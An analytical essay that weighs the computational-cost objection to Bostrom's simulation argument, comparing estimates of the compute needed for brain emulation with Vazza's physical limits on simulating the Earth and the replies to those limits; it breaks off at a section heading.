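# The Computational-Cost Objection to the Simulation Argument

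## Bostrom's argument, his cost estimate and his reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) set out the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*. He imagined advanced civilizations running ancestor-simulations, which are computer simulations of the whole mental history of humankind, or of people like us, detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. If civilizations run a great many of these, most people with experiences like ours are inside one, and it would be odd to assume that we are the exceptions.

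The computational-cost objection is that nobody could run a great many simulations, or perhaps even one. Simulating a universe, or even the history of a single planet, may take more computation than the laws of physics allow. Bostrom replies that the simulators need only simulate minds, plus enough of a world to keep those minds from noticing anything wrong. So the dispute is largely about two quantities, the computation used for simulated brains (mind cost) and the computation used for the world around them (environment cost).

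### The three possibilities and the formula

The argument concludes that at least one of these is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization has most of the technology that physical law permits.
2. Almost none of those that do get there run ancestor-simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

Only the third proposition is the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. He assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number.

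Bostrom takes one assumption from the philosophy of mind, substrate-independence, the view that a conscious mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the right computation takes place. He needs only a modest version, in which replicating the brain's computational processes down to roughly the level of individual synapses (the junctions between neurons) would be enough to produce a conscious mind. The level of detail required also determines how much computation a simulated mind needs, so anyone who thinks experience depends on finer structure should expect a higher estimate.

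The rest is counting:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to technological maturity.
- f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

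The 1 in the denominator represents each civilization's single unsimulated history. The number of people per history cancels out because the calculation uses the same number for simulated and real histories.

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred matures and that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations. If each interested civilization runs a million, the product of these three numbers is 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. If each runs ten thousand, f_sim is one half. If each runs one, f_sim is about one in ten thousand.

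Bostrom gets from a fraction to a belief with what he calls a bland indifference principle. Someone who knows that a fraction x of people like them live in simulations, and who has no evidence about which group they belong to, should believe with confidence x that they live in one. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If a fraction x of the population carries it, someone whose genes have never been sequenced should believe with confidence x that they carry it.

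### Where cost enters

The cost of running simulations affects the argument through N_I. Bostrom argues that N_I is so enormous that f_sim can stay well below one only if f_P or f_I is close to zero, and his three-way conclusion follows from this. If N_I is small, all three possibilities could be false together. Civilizations might often mature and strongly want to simulate their ancestors, while almost everyone still lived in base reality, the level that is not itself a simulation.

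A successful cost objection therefore removes a premise, and the conclusion no longer follows. It gives no reason to expect early extinction or a general loss of interest in the past. However, Bostrom words the second possibility in two ways. In the abstract, it is that civilizations do not run a significant number of simulations, which would be true by default if simulations needed more computation than any civilization could supply. In the paper's conclusion, it concerns what civilizations want to do, and the amount of computation needed is no evidence about that.

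### The 2003 estimate

Bostrom takes his figures for the brain from two kinds of calculation. Researchers had already reproduced one small piece of nervous tissue in software, the part of the retina that enhances contrast, and scaling its cost up to the whole brain gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. He then multiplies by the length of human history, as lived from the inside:

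10¹¹ people × 50 years each × 3×10⁷ seconds per year = 1.5×10²⁰ seconds of life

At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations for each of those seconds, the total is 1.5×10³⁴ to 1.5×10³⁷ operations. The paper gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is too low by a factor of about fifteen.

The slip matters little, because the estimate for the brain already spans a factor of a thousand and the available computing power far exceeds either version of the total. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and says that it could run an ancestor-simulation using less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the multiplication corrected, the most demanding case needs about fifteen millionths.

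The 10⁴² figure is a rough estimate from a working manuscript by Robert Bradbury. It can be checked against the other design Bostrom cites, Eric Drexler's sugar-cube-sized processor, which would run at 10²¹ instructions per second. Reaching 10⁴² would take 10²¹ of these processors, which would fill only about a millionth of the Earth's volume. That leaves plenty of room for cooling and power supplies, which Drexler's size figure excludes, but it doesn't show whether anyone could supply enough energy to run the machine.

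In a year the planet-sized computer performs about 3×10⁴⁹ operations, enough for some 3×10¹³ simulations at 10³⁶ operations each, or 2×10¹² at the corrected upper figure. Simulating the environment could therefore multiply the operations needed per simulation by around 10¹³ (10¹² on the corrected figure) before the computer could run only one a year. One simulation is too few for the argument unless f_P and f_I are both high. But Bostrom expects a mature civilization to build a great many of these computers, and it would presumably run them for more than a year.

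*Simulation Inferences*, an essay on gwern.net, tests the same margin in another way. It supposes that Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the computation needed is five orders of magnitude too low, and compares the corrected figure with the physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical limit for a one-kilogram computer, 5×10⁵⁰ operations per second. A computer at that limit could still simulate billions of human histories every second. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's limit. Bostrom mentions the limit but does not use it in his calculation.

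The computation for the environment has to come out of this spare capacity, because the estimate of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations covers only minds. Bostrom finds it plausible that brains would account for most of the total, and he supports this by describing how simulators could use less computation on the environment. He doesn't estimate how much computation the environment would need.

### Newer figures for the brain

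Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements for brain emulation "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. They estimate the requirements for two models. The simpler one uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The more detailed one gives each neuron five electrically distinct compartments and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. The team's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives the human-scale requirement as about 10¹⁹ floating-point operations per second, with one to three petabytes of memory. This processing speed is a hundred times the top of Bostrom's 2003 range.

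Much of the gap arises because the 2025 figure assumes a program that updates every synapse about ten thousand times a second, whether or not anything is happening there, while the high figure in the 2003 paper counts synapses only when they fire. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from 1.4×10¹⁹ for the richer case and attributes 98% of it to synapses. Switching to a program that computes mainly when signals arrive, and making a few other adjustments, lowers its rough estimate to between 3×10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts a still lower figure, 10¹⁵, from a survey by the researcher Joe Carlsmith.

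Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. They ran 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer at a sustained 2.4×10¹⁶ operations per second. That figure is the computer's speed. They give no ratio of machine time to brain time, so it doesn't show how much computation a second of brain activity takes. Their synapses are also fixed, so the network cannot learn. The 10¹⁹ estimate has a similar limitation, because both of the cases Zanichelli and colleagues considered leave out long-term changes in synapses. Neither could form the new memories that people in an ancestor-simulation would need to remember their lives.

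The true figure could therefore be much higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ for the three levels of detail that workshop participants thought most plausible. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the study's full range was 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. The table applies the 2003 calculation to several of these figures, treating the different kinds of "operation" as equivalent, which is good enough at this level of precision.

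| Operations per second per brain | Source of the figure | Operations for one human history | Histories per planet-sized computer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Bostrom, low | 1.5×10³⁴ | 2×10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom, high | 1.5×10³⁷ | 2×10¹² |
| 10¹⁹ | Zanichelli and colleagues | 1.5×10³⁹ | 2×10¹⁰ |
| 10²² | 2008 study, via AI Impacts | 1.5×10⁴² | 2×10⁷ |
| 10²⁵ | 2008 study, via AI Impacts | 1.5×10⁴⁵ | 20,000 |
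| 10³⁰ | 2008 study, via Zanichelli and colleagues | 1.5×10⁵⁰ | 0.2 |

The computation needed to simulate minds looks like a poor basis for the objection on its own. Even if each mind took 10²⁵ operations per second, one computer could run twenty thousand human histories a year. But each higher estimate in the table leaves less spare computation for the environment, which might need it. At 10²⁵, if simulating the world took about twenty thousand times as much computation as simulating the minds in it, the computer could run only one history a year.

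### How the reply keeps the world cheap

Bostrom concedes that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible" unless someone discovers radically new physics. That would be a full-physics simulation, which computes every part of its world continuously at a fixed fine scale, whether or not anyone is looking. He instead defends the observer-level simulation, which computes minds in detail and the rest of the world only as far as those minds could notice. In the FAQ, he says that critics who demand a full-physics simulation, including the astrophysicist Franco Vazza in his energy calculations, miss the point.

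The limited bandwidth of the human senses gives Bostrom's reply some initial support. A person takes in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, and Bostrom correctly infers that delivering this input takes negligible computation compared with simulating the cortex. But working out what the input should contain could take much more computation than delivering it, just as a one-line weather report can take a supercomputer hours to produce. The reply therefore depends on its proposed computational savings to reduce that work.

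The simulators could leave out some of the world. Bostrom's example is the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, which nobody visits. The simulators could not leave out the whole interior, because seismographs record earthquake waves that pass through it. They would still need a coarse model of rock and molten metal that gave the right readings.

A simulation can keep distant stars and galaxies in highly compressed form, because it has to reproduce only the few properties that people can observe from Earth or from spacecraft in the solar system. A star might be stored as just a position, a spectrum and a record of how its light varies. *Simulation Inferences* suggests also storing the results of repeated calculations and reusing them. A program called Hashlife does this for the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which the same patterns keep recurring, and the speed-up can be enormous.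 No one knows how much our own world repeats itself in ways a simulation could use.

The simulators may have to simulate large objects in inhabited places continuously, but microscopic detail can wait until somebody looks, which is known as on-demand rendering. What appears in an electron microscope has to look unsuspicious, but Bostrom observes that the viewer usually cannot check it against unexamined parts of the microscopic world. He makes an exception for devices, above all computers, that use hidden microscopic processes to produce checkable results, and would simulate those continuously.

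To render details only on demand, simulators need to know in advance when someone will look. Because the observers' brains are part of the program, the simulators could track everyone's beliefs in detail, see that a biologist was about to use a microscope, and fill in what the biologist would see. The FAQ also describes simulators reading sensory neurons and internal states to anticipate shifts of gaze and attention.

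If something goes wrong anyway, Bostrom says the simulators can edit the brains of the people who noticed, or rewind to just before the error and run that stretch again differently, so that nobody comes across it.

### Games, dreams and superintelligent patching

The FAQ answers the cost objection under its sixth question and adds some comparisons meant to make the answer easier to believe. One is with computer games, where graphics programs draw only what a player can see. Some games also use procedural generation, in which the program creates the landscape as the player reaches it. Typically a fixed rule turns each location into terrain, so the program can produce the same hill on every visit without storing it.

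Feng and colleagues also use procedural generation inside their simulated brain. Their program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a fixed seed each time the neuron fires. In a test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. The method works because those synapses never change. The seed alone could not regenerate a synapse changed by learning, or the hill after somebody had dug a mine in it, because it doesn't record those changes. Procedural generation is therefore a good model for untouched wilderness but much less suited to a planet full of people who alter things and write down what they find.

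Bostrom also compares simulations to dreams. He notes that a sleeping brain produces scenes that convince the dreamer, even though the dreamer has plenty of waking life to compare them with, which a simulated person may never have had. This is decent evidence that convincing experience can take little computation, since a single brain both produces the scenes and experiences them. It is weaker evidence that a simulated world could be kept consistent with little computation, because a dreamer is alone, keeps no records and seldom checks anything twice. Bostrom himself describes the typical dream as full of fantastic anomalies. The dreamer's failure to notice them is more like the result of editing an observer than of building a coherent world.

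Bostrom also relies heavily on superintelligent AI, which would perfect these techniques in advance and, while the simulation ran, invent details as needed and fix inconsistencies. The simulators might have had eons to practise. But Bostrom does not estimate how much computation this AI would need, and inventing a detail that fits everything already recorded might sometimes take more computation than simulating it in full.

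### Lower resolution, delayed computation and repair

The reply presents these economies as one package, but they save computation in different ways and fail in different circumstances.

Lower resolution means that the simulators never compute fine detail, such as the microscopic structure of deep rock or the interiors of distant stars. This saves computation and is safe as long as no observation depends on the missing detail. The saving shrinks as instruments improve. For example, the simulators could render a star as a point of light in 1600, but they would need to give it a spectrum by 1900.

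Delayed computation produces detail only when someone looks for it. How much this saves depends on how often people look, which would be often in a simulated civilization with millions of microscopes. Detail supplied late must also agree with everything people have already observed, including the later effects of the thing they are only now examining. Lower resolution doesn't face this condition in the same form. In his remark about the electron microscope, Bostrom in effect claims that the condition is usually easy to meet. He asserts this from the point of view of the observers, who rarely check, and doesn't account for the work the simulators would have to do.

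Repairing errors saves no computation directly, but it lets the simulators be careless elsewhere, and it adds little to the 2003 estimate. With eight billion people alive, rerunning ten seconds of the world uses 8×10¹⁰ seconds of simulated life, against 1.5×10²⁰ for the whole of history. The simulators could do that nearly two billion times before doubling the computation used to simulate minds. Errors that take longer to surface require more computation to repair. If two laboratories compare archives and find a contradiction that goes back twenty years, the simulators must either rerun those twenty years, which takes about 3% of the computation needed to simulate all the minds in human history, or find and alter every memory, notebook and data file relevant to it.

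## Energy and information limits on simulating the Earth

Bostrom did not estimate how much computation simulating the environment would require. Vazza (2025) does so in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, using the physics of information. His paper is the most detailed physical version of the cost objection so far. He concludes that no universe with our laws and constants could simulate ours, or even a coarse version of the Earth, however advanced its technology became.

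### How much a region can hold, and what erasing costs

Vazza starts from the Bekenstein bound, the greatest amount of information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. In bits, it is:

I_max = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

E is the energy in the region, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and R is the radius of the smallest sphere that fits around the region. ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and c is the speed of light. Packing more information into the region takes more energy, and enough energy in a small space collapses into a black hole. A black hole reaches the bound, according to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026).

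Vazza then calculates the energy those bits require. Erasing a bit reduces the number of states a memory could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear elsewhere, as heat. The minimum heat per bit is k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer gives off the heat. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, this is about 2.6×10⁻²³ joules. He counts that energy once for every bit when the simulation starts, and roughly the same amount again at every time step.

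### From the universe to a coarse Earth

| What the computer simulates | Finest detail | Bits | Energy to write them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6×10⁻³³ cm | 3.5×10¹²⁴ | 9×10¹⁰¹ joules |
| Earth at the Planck scale | 1.6×10⁻³³ cm | 9.8×10⁷⁴ | 2.6×10⁵² joules |
| Coarse Earth | 1.2×10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65×10⁵¹ | 4.3×10²⁸ joules |

The visible universe cannot be simulated, because writing down its bits would take about 3×10³⁰ times the energy it contains. A limit given in *Natural Intelligence* (2025) also supports this conclusion: the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10¹²⁰ bits in its whole existence.

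Vazza first considers simulating the Earth down to the Planck scale, the tiny length at which physicists expect current theories of space and gravity to break down. Writing the required bits once would take about as much energy as the total mass-energy of a globular cluster, a ball of several hundred thousand stars. After about a million time steps, the total energy used would match the mass-energy of the Milky Way. Memory is also a problem, because the best realistic design he cites, a computer the size of Jupiter, would store only about 10⁴⁷ bits.

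Both are full-physics simulations, which Bostrom had already called infeasible. The coarse Earth is a more serious challenge to Bostrom, because Vazza tries to include only the detail that human instruments have probed. More energetic particles have shorter wavelengths, so the most energetic particle observed sets the finest scale. Vazza does not use the Large Hadron Collider to set this scale, which reaches about 10⁻¹⁶ cm but only inside a 27-kilometre ring. Cosmic rays reach 10⁻²⁴ cm but probe only the last hundred kilometres or so of air, so a simulator could model the rest of the planet much more coarsely. Earthquake waves reveal the deep interior, but only features about 100 kilometres across or larger.

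That leaves neutrinos, which interact with matter so rarely that they can pass through the planet. The most energetic one on record had about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2×10⁻²¹ cm. Vazza multiplies his Planck-scale figure for the Earth by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to this wavelength and gets 1.65×10⁵¹ bits. Writing those bits once would take as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, and he grants that an advanced civilization might manage this.

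### Running the coarse Earth on a black hole

The coarse simulation of the Earth becomes infeasible when it has to run forward in time. Vazza sets the time step to the 4.1×10⁻³² seconds that light takes to cross 1.2×10⁻²¹ cm, so each simulated second requires about 2.4×10³¹ steps.

Vazza chooses a black hole as the computer, following Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Lloyd showed that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, and that a black hole is the most compressed computer possible. A black hole just big enough to store the coarse Earth would have a radius of about a nanometre and roughly one seven-millionth of the Earth's mass. Vazza calculates that it could perform between 8×10¹⁵ and 5.6×10¹⁷ operations on each bit per second, depending on its temperature.

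At the higher speed, one simulated second takes 4.2×10¹³ seconds of computing. This is about 1.3 million years, not the 14 million given in both the preprint and the journal version. At the lower speed, it takes 3×10¹⁵ seconds, or about 100 million years. Running the simulation in real time would require at least 10⁶⁶ watts, equivalent to converting the mass of about 6×10¹⁸ Suns into energy every second.

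Multiplying the bits by the steps gives the total work:

1.65×10⁵¹ bits × 2.4×10³¹ steps = 4×10⁸² bit updates per simulated second

By Bostrom's figures, simulating the brains of eight billion people takes between 8×10²³ and 8×10²⁶ operations per second. Simulating the coarse Earth therefore takes at least 5×10⁵⁵ times as much computation as simulating the minds on it. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could handle an environment that took about 10¹² or 10¹³ times as much computation as the minds, so it could not run this one. This comparison crudely treats a bit update as equivalent to a brain operation, but no reasonable conversion between the two would close the gap.

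The gap is so large because Bostrom counts only brains, while Vazza counts every bit of a planet, down to the centre of its core, at time steps set by the most energetic neutrino on record.

### Is the maximum also the minimum?

The Bekenstein bound is the maximum amount of information a region could hold. Vazza uses it as the amount a simulator must store, but the amount needed can be far smaller. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume can hold about 10³¹ bits, but only as a plasma at around a billion degrees. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. At one bit per nucleus, the Earth would need 6×10⁴⁹ bits, which is smaller than the Planck-scale figure by a factor of more than 10²⁵.

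Vazza considers whether a simulation could need much less information than he calculated. In earlier research, he found that about 4×10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe statistically how the large-scale web of galaxies evolves, compared with 3.5×10¹²⁴ bits for the whole universe. He still thinks it implausible that his totals could fall by several orders of magnitude, because an error-free simulation of a system with structure on many scales seems to need far more than a statistical summary. That may be so, but Bostrom did not propose an error-free simulation.

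This criticism applies less to the coarse Earth. Its 1.65×10⁵¹ bits come to about 28 per atomic nucleus, which is not excessive for a model that tracks atoms. The main obstacle is the time step. Lloyd estimates that the natural interactions between nuclei and electrons in ordinary matter would support about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. If the simulators updated the coarse Earth at that rate, the black hole could run it faster than real time. The claim that even a coarse Earth is impossible therefore depends very heavily on one kind of particle.

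### The neutrino that sets the clock

*KM3-230213A* (Distefano, 2026) reviews the record-energy neutrino that the KM3NeT detector observed deep in the Mediterranean in February 2023. The particle arrived almost horizontally, through the equivalent of about 300 kilometres of water, so it did not cross the Earth, which is largely opaque to neutrinos at such energies. The detection is therefore no evidence about how finely a simulator must model the core.

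Correcting for this still leaves the simulation far out of reach. Vazza also cites a steady background of neutrinos with energies up to 2×10¹⁵ electronvolts. If those neutrinos set the grid scale instead, the grid would be fifty times coarser and the total would fall by a factor of 125,000, to about 3×10⁷⁷ bit updates per second.

More importantly, almost all neutrinos pass through the planet without leaving a trace, and the simulators do not need to compute a neutrino that nobody detects. They only have to produce the detector's data. In the record event, light reached 3,672 sensors in a pattern that fitted one fast particle. The detector was registering about four events of all kinds per second at the time.

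Physicists already simulate data of this sort. Distefano describes how they estimated the neutrino's energy by simulating neutrinos striking matter in a large volume around the detector and following the particles that came out. Their programs use random draws to decide what each particle does, and don't need a grid as fine as the particle's wavelength. Vazza's claim that a coarser simulation would be incompatible with the neutrino data is therefore too strong. He allows in a footnote that the simulator could use a "modest amount" of extra computing to produce fake data for astronomers, and this seems to apply to neutrino astronomers too. Like any detail supplied late, though, the fake data would have to agree with everything else people measure.

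In case neutrinos don't determine the simulation's time step, Vazza also considers the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory, about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. He finds that a simulated second could then take up to about 10,000 seconds to compute. But this estimate again assumes that the whole planet must be simulated at a resolution only a few laboratories need.

### Reversible computing and slow simulations

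The energy figures assume that the computer erases information as it runs. Lloyd explains that it doesn't have to, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps, which it could undo to return to its earlier state. In principle, such steps give off no heat.

Vazza answers that some erasure is unavoidable, both in logical operations such as AND, where different inputs can give the same output, and in error correction. He is right about error correction, but Lloyd describes a reversible gate that computes AND without erasure by keeping the inputs alongside the result. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, objects that reversible computing may greatly reduce the energy needed for error correction. That is plausible, because the energy would then depend on the number of errors rather than the number of operations,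 but the coarse Earth involves so many operations that even rare errors add up.

If every bit update erased a bit at 2.7 kelvin, simulating one second would take the energy of about 6×10¹² Suns. If only errors required erasure, and one update in ten billion produced an error, it would still take nearly 600 Suns. Simulating a planet this way would require an error rate many orders of magnitude lower still. Energy would not be an obstacle to simulating only brains, because erasing one bit for each of 8×10²⁶ operations per second would take only about two megawatts, even at room temperature.

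Reversible computing does not shorten the running time, which comes from the limit on computing speed. But the simulators can let the simulation run slowly. The people inside would not notice even if each second took a million years to compute, because their thoughts and clocks would slow down together.

At the slower of Vazza's two speeds, simulating 5,000 years of history would take 1.5×10¹⁹ years, about a billion times the present age of the universe, and base reality would have to last that long. Vazza estimates that the black hole would survive for at least 10³⁵ seconds, or 3×10²⁷ years, before it evaporated, so the computation would have time to finish. His claim that such timescales make the simulation "entirely implausible for any purpose" is therefore a judgement about what simulators would want. It may well be right, since few projects are worth waiting 10¹⁹ years for. In Bostrom's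 formula, it lowers f_I, the fraction of mature civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations.

Allowing more time for the simulation doesn't reduce the number of errors to correct, so the simulators would need extreme reliability as well as a very long time. They would also need a black hole that works as a computer. Lloyd says that no known technology could compress matter enough to make one, and that without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody can tell whether the limits are reachable.

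### Experience or physics?

Bostrom's complaint that Vazza misses the point is fair about the Planck-scale calculations but a little hasty about the coarse Earth calculation, where Vazza at least tries to work out what observers could detect. However, that calculation requires the detail needed for the most demanding observation everywhere at once.

Edge and Brown (2026) replied at greater length in a commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which published the original paper. They also make their case in an essay based on the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They accept that the three calculations are probably correct but argue that experience is what needs to be simulated. Like Bostrom, they propose that the simulators produce an experiment's result only when somebody performs the experiment. The result would have to be lawful and match what other people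 report.

Their evidence that experience takes little computation to simulate is weaker. They cite Markus Meister and Jieyu Zheng's estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second. But that rate measures the output of the brain's processing, and the brain may perform 10¹⁷ operations or more to produce it.

In posts on Mastodon in April 2026, Vazza joked that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever. He stood by his result and said he had tested the versions of the simulation hypothesis that physics can test.

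The paper does not rule out two other versions. One is a simulation of a single mind, with everything else a detailed hallucination, which Vazza says poses no obvious computing problem. The other is a simulation run from a universe unlike ours. He generated a million imaginary universes by randomly varying six physical constants, then looked for any in which the coarse Earth simulation could run fast enough on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, with the speed and power requirements rescaled for each universe. Some could, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude. He did not try to determine whether life could exist in them, and he considers universes with entirely different laws untestable.

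Bostrom also notes that base reality might permit far more powerful computers than our physics does. This keeps the simulation hypothesis possible, but it isn't enough for the simulation argument, because Bostrom derives the argument's enormous number of simulations from what civilizations could build under the physics we observe. If that physics ruled out ancestor-simulations of every kind, simulators with other laws would be only a possibility. Bostrom therefore needs observer-level simulations to be feasible under physics like ours.

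Vazza argues against simulations that include detail only where people look. He says that people who share a world need a consistent model of it, and that once they start doing physics experiments the model "quickly escalates" into a planet simulated down to very small scales. Edge and Brown reply that this is an assertion. They are right that he gives no calculation, but they give none for their alternative either. The work needed for a shared world with detail only where people look could lie almost anywhere between the 10²⁷ operations per second for the brains and the 4×10⁸² for the coarse Earth.

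## Whether details can be filled in late without contradiction

How much work this takes, within that enormous range, depends on how hard it is to make late details agree with existing records and with every check people make afterwards. Sometimes one stored number is enough to ensure this agreement. In other cases the simulators would have needed to do the whole computation at the proper time.

### Two laboratories and one rock

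Suppose a geologist breaks a piece of granite off a cliff that nobody has studied. Until then, the simulators have stored little more than the cliff's appearance. One laboratory measures how much of the uranium in the granite's zircon crystals has turned into lead. Another measures how much of the potassium in its mica has turned into argon. Uranium and potassium decay at different rates, but both measurements should give the same age.

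If the simulators decide that the rock is a billion years old, the zircon must hold about 0.168 atoms of lead-206 for every atom of uranium-238, and the mica about 0.078 atoms of argon-40 for every atom of potassium-40. Once the first laboratory has measured one ratio, the simulators can no longer choose the other ratio freely. But they can store the age, apply a formula whenever somebody measures something, and add realistic error, all without simulating a billion years of decay.

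The surrounding rocks make this harder. Sediments that settled on top of the granite must be younger than it is, and the magnetism the granite acquired while cooling must fit the continent's position at the time. Real dates also disagree sometimes, because later heating can drive argon out of mica while leaving the lead in zircon. Geologists then look for signs of the heating in nearby rocks, so the simulators must supply those signs too. They therefore need a consistent history of the region rather than a single stored age.

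That history could still take up little storage. A million bits for every cubic kilometre of the top ten kilometres of crust is about 5×10¹⁵ bits, and the Jupiter-sized computer in Vazza's paper would store 10⁴⁷. Working out a history that makes geological sense would also take computation, and that amount is harder to estimate. But a few quantities, such as ages, temperatures and pressures, determine most of what the instruments could find, so filling in the details late looks fairly manageable here.

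### Hossenfelder's objection

On her blog, Backreaction (2017), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objected that advocates of the simulation hypothesis skip the difficult task of explaining how a programmer would notice that a simulated mind was about to find a contradiction, and where the consistent data to prevent it would come from. Physicists themselves find it difficult to come up with consistent explanations of their observations. She added that if the programmer could predict what a brain would investigate next, there would be no point in running the simulation.

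The point about prediction is the weaker one, because the simulators don't need to predict where people will look. Hossenfelder argues, in a Literary Hub extract from her 2022 book, that such prediction assumes consciousness is computationally reducible, meaning that some shortcut gives the result without running every step. But the simulators can run the brain until its owner looks into the microscope, pause the simulation, compute the image and carry on without anyone inside noticing.

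Hossenfelder's (2021) question about the data is much better. She compares the problem to climate modelling. Climate models cannot resolve anything smaller than about 10 kilometres, but modellers can't leave out the smaller motions, because these affect the larger ones. They use approximations instead, and they know whether these work only because they can compare them with observations. A programmer who had only the simulation could not make that comparison.

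The example partly favours the simulators, though. A climate model can be wrong because it has to match a real climate. In a simulation, whatever the program produces is the weather, and nobody inside can trace a particular storm back to the small eddies that should have caused it. The approximation only has to produce storms that a meteorologist would find consistent with physical laws. The simulators could test the approximation by simulating a small region in full for a while, and if their own world resembles ours, they could also compare the results with real weather.

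Hossenfelder is right that Bostrom offers no algorithm for filling in details late without contradiction across a whole world. She explained in a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, that she wasn't calling such a simulation impossible, only saying that nobody presently knows how to do it. The missing algorithm leaves a large gap in the case that simulations could need little computation, but it doesn't show that such simulations are impossible.

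### Changing the evidence

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Hossenfelder in *Reversible Simulations*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that the simulators would control every instrument, recording and computer available to simulated physicists. If a measurement revealed a flaw, the simulators could change the reading, the stored data or the result of the analysis without having to edit anyone's memory. They could even wait until a journal accepted an article about the flaw, then rewind the simulation and add more physical detail.

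Hanson expects reversible computers to make rewinding cheap, but they would still have to undo every step and then compute the replacement history.

The simulators would also have to watch constantly. They could leave two contradictory data files alone for years, but they would have to notice when a student compared them and understand what the student was about to conclude. Hanson grants that they might need to understand physics as well as the simulated physicists do. Bostrom's estimates allow for a lot of this monitoring. If interpreting a brain took ten times as much computation as running it, the total computation per mind would rise elevenfold, but his planet-sized computer could still run more than a hundred billion human histories a year.

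If simulators can alter any evidence, a failed search for contradictions is almost no evidence about whether contradictions exist. Bostrom answers that the simulation hypothesis is still testable, because a window could pop up announcing that we live in a simulation, or we could learn something about how often civilizations survive to maturity. Either would be evidence about the hypothesis, but neither would show that filling in details late takes little computation. Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, is impatient with computational shortcuts for a similar reason. He doesn't care about them unless they have observable consequences, in which case he wants somebody to say what those are.

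For the cost objection, the problem with "the simulators would fix it" is that it gives no estimate of how much computation the environment would require. The same answer applies whether a contradiction would take a moment to repair or more computation than a planet-sized computer could supply.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage proposed in 2014 that physicists look for traces of a simulation's grid in the directions the most energetic cosmic rays come from. Bostrom replies that a uniform grid covering the universe would waste a huge amount of computation, and that physicists' grid simulations already use techniques that remove such traces.

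### Why computers are an exception

Bostrom argues that a simulation would have to simulate computers continuously because their users can check the results. SHA-256, a standard security function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint, illustrates why inventing those results late could take so much computation. A researcher can publish the fingerprint of a data file now and release the file a year later, and anyone can then check that the two match.

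If the simulators have computed the file, computing its fingerprint takes almost no work. If they made up the fingerprint first, they would later have to find a file that produces it. If they have no better method than trial and error, this would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. Even at one operation per attempt, the planet-sized computer would need 10³⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The simulators could instead rewind the year or alter every copy of the fingerprint, but simulating the researcher's computer properly from the start would be much easier.

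In 2003, Bostrom called the world's computing power negligible by the standards of a mature civilization. He added in a footnote that as people build more and faster computers, simulating those computers might eventually take more computation than simulating nervous systems.

A rough calculation suggests that this may not be far off. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision arithmetic operations per second. Ten million of them, as a rough guess at the world's supply in 2025, would perform 10²². That is less than the 8×10²³ to 8×10²⁶ operations per second that eight billion brains need on Bostrom's figures. But he suggests simulating computers down to individual logic elements, and one multiplication uses roughly a thousand of those, so the chips perform about 10²⁵ logic steps per second, which is already within the range for the brains.

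The simulators could probably avoid much of this work. A user sees the result of a multiplication, not the separate logic steps, so the program could usually multiply the numbers directly. Computers are also recent. A year at 10²⁵ steps per second adds 3×10³² steps, about 2% of the lowest estimate for all the minds in human history, although fifty such years would match it. Computers could therefore undermine Bostrom's claim that brains account for most of the computation. The simulation would still be feasible, since 10²⁵ steps is a tiny fraction of what his planet-sized computer performs in a second.

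### Quantum systems and the 2017 headlines

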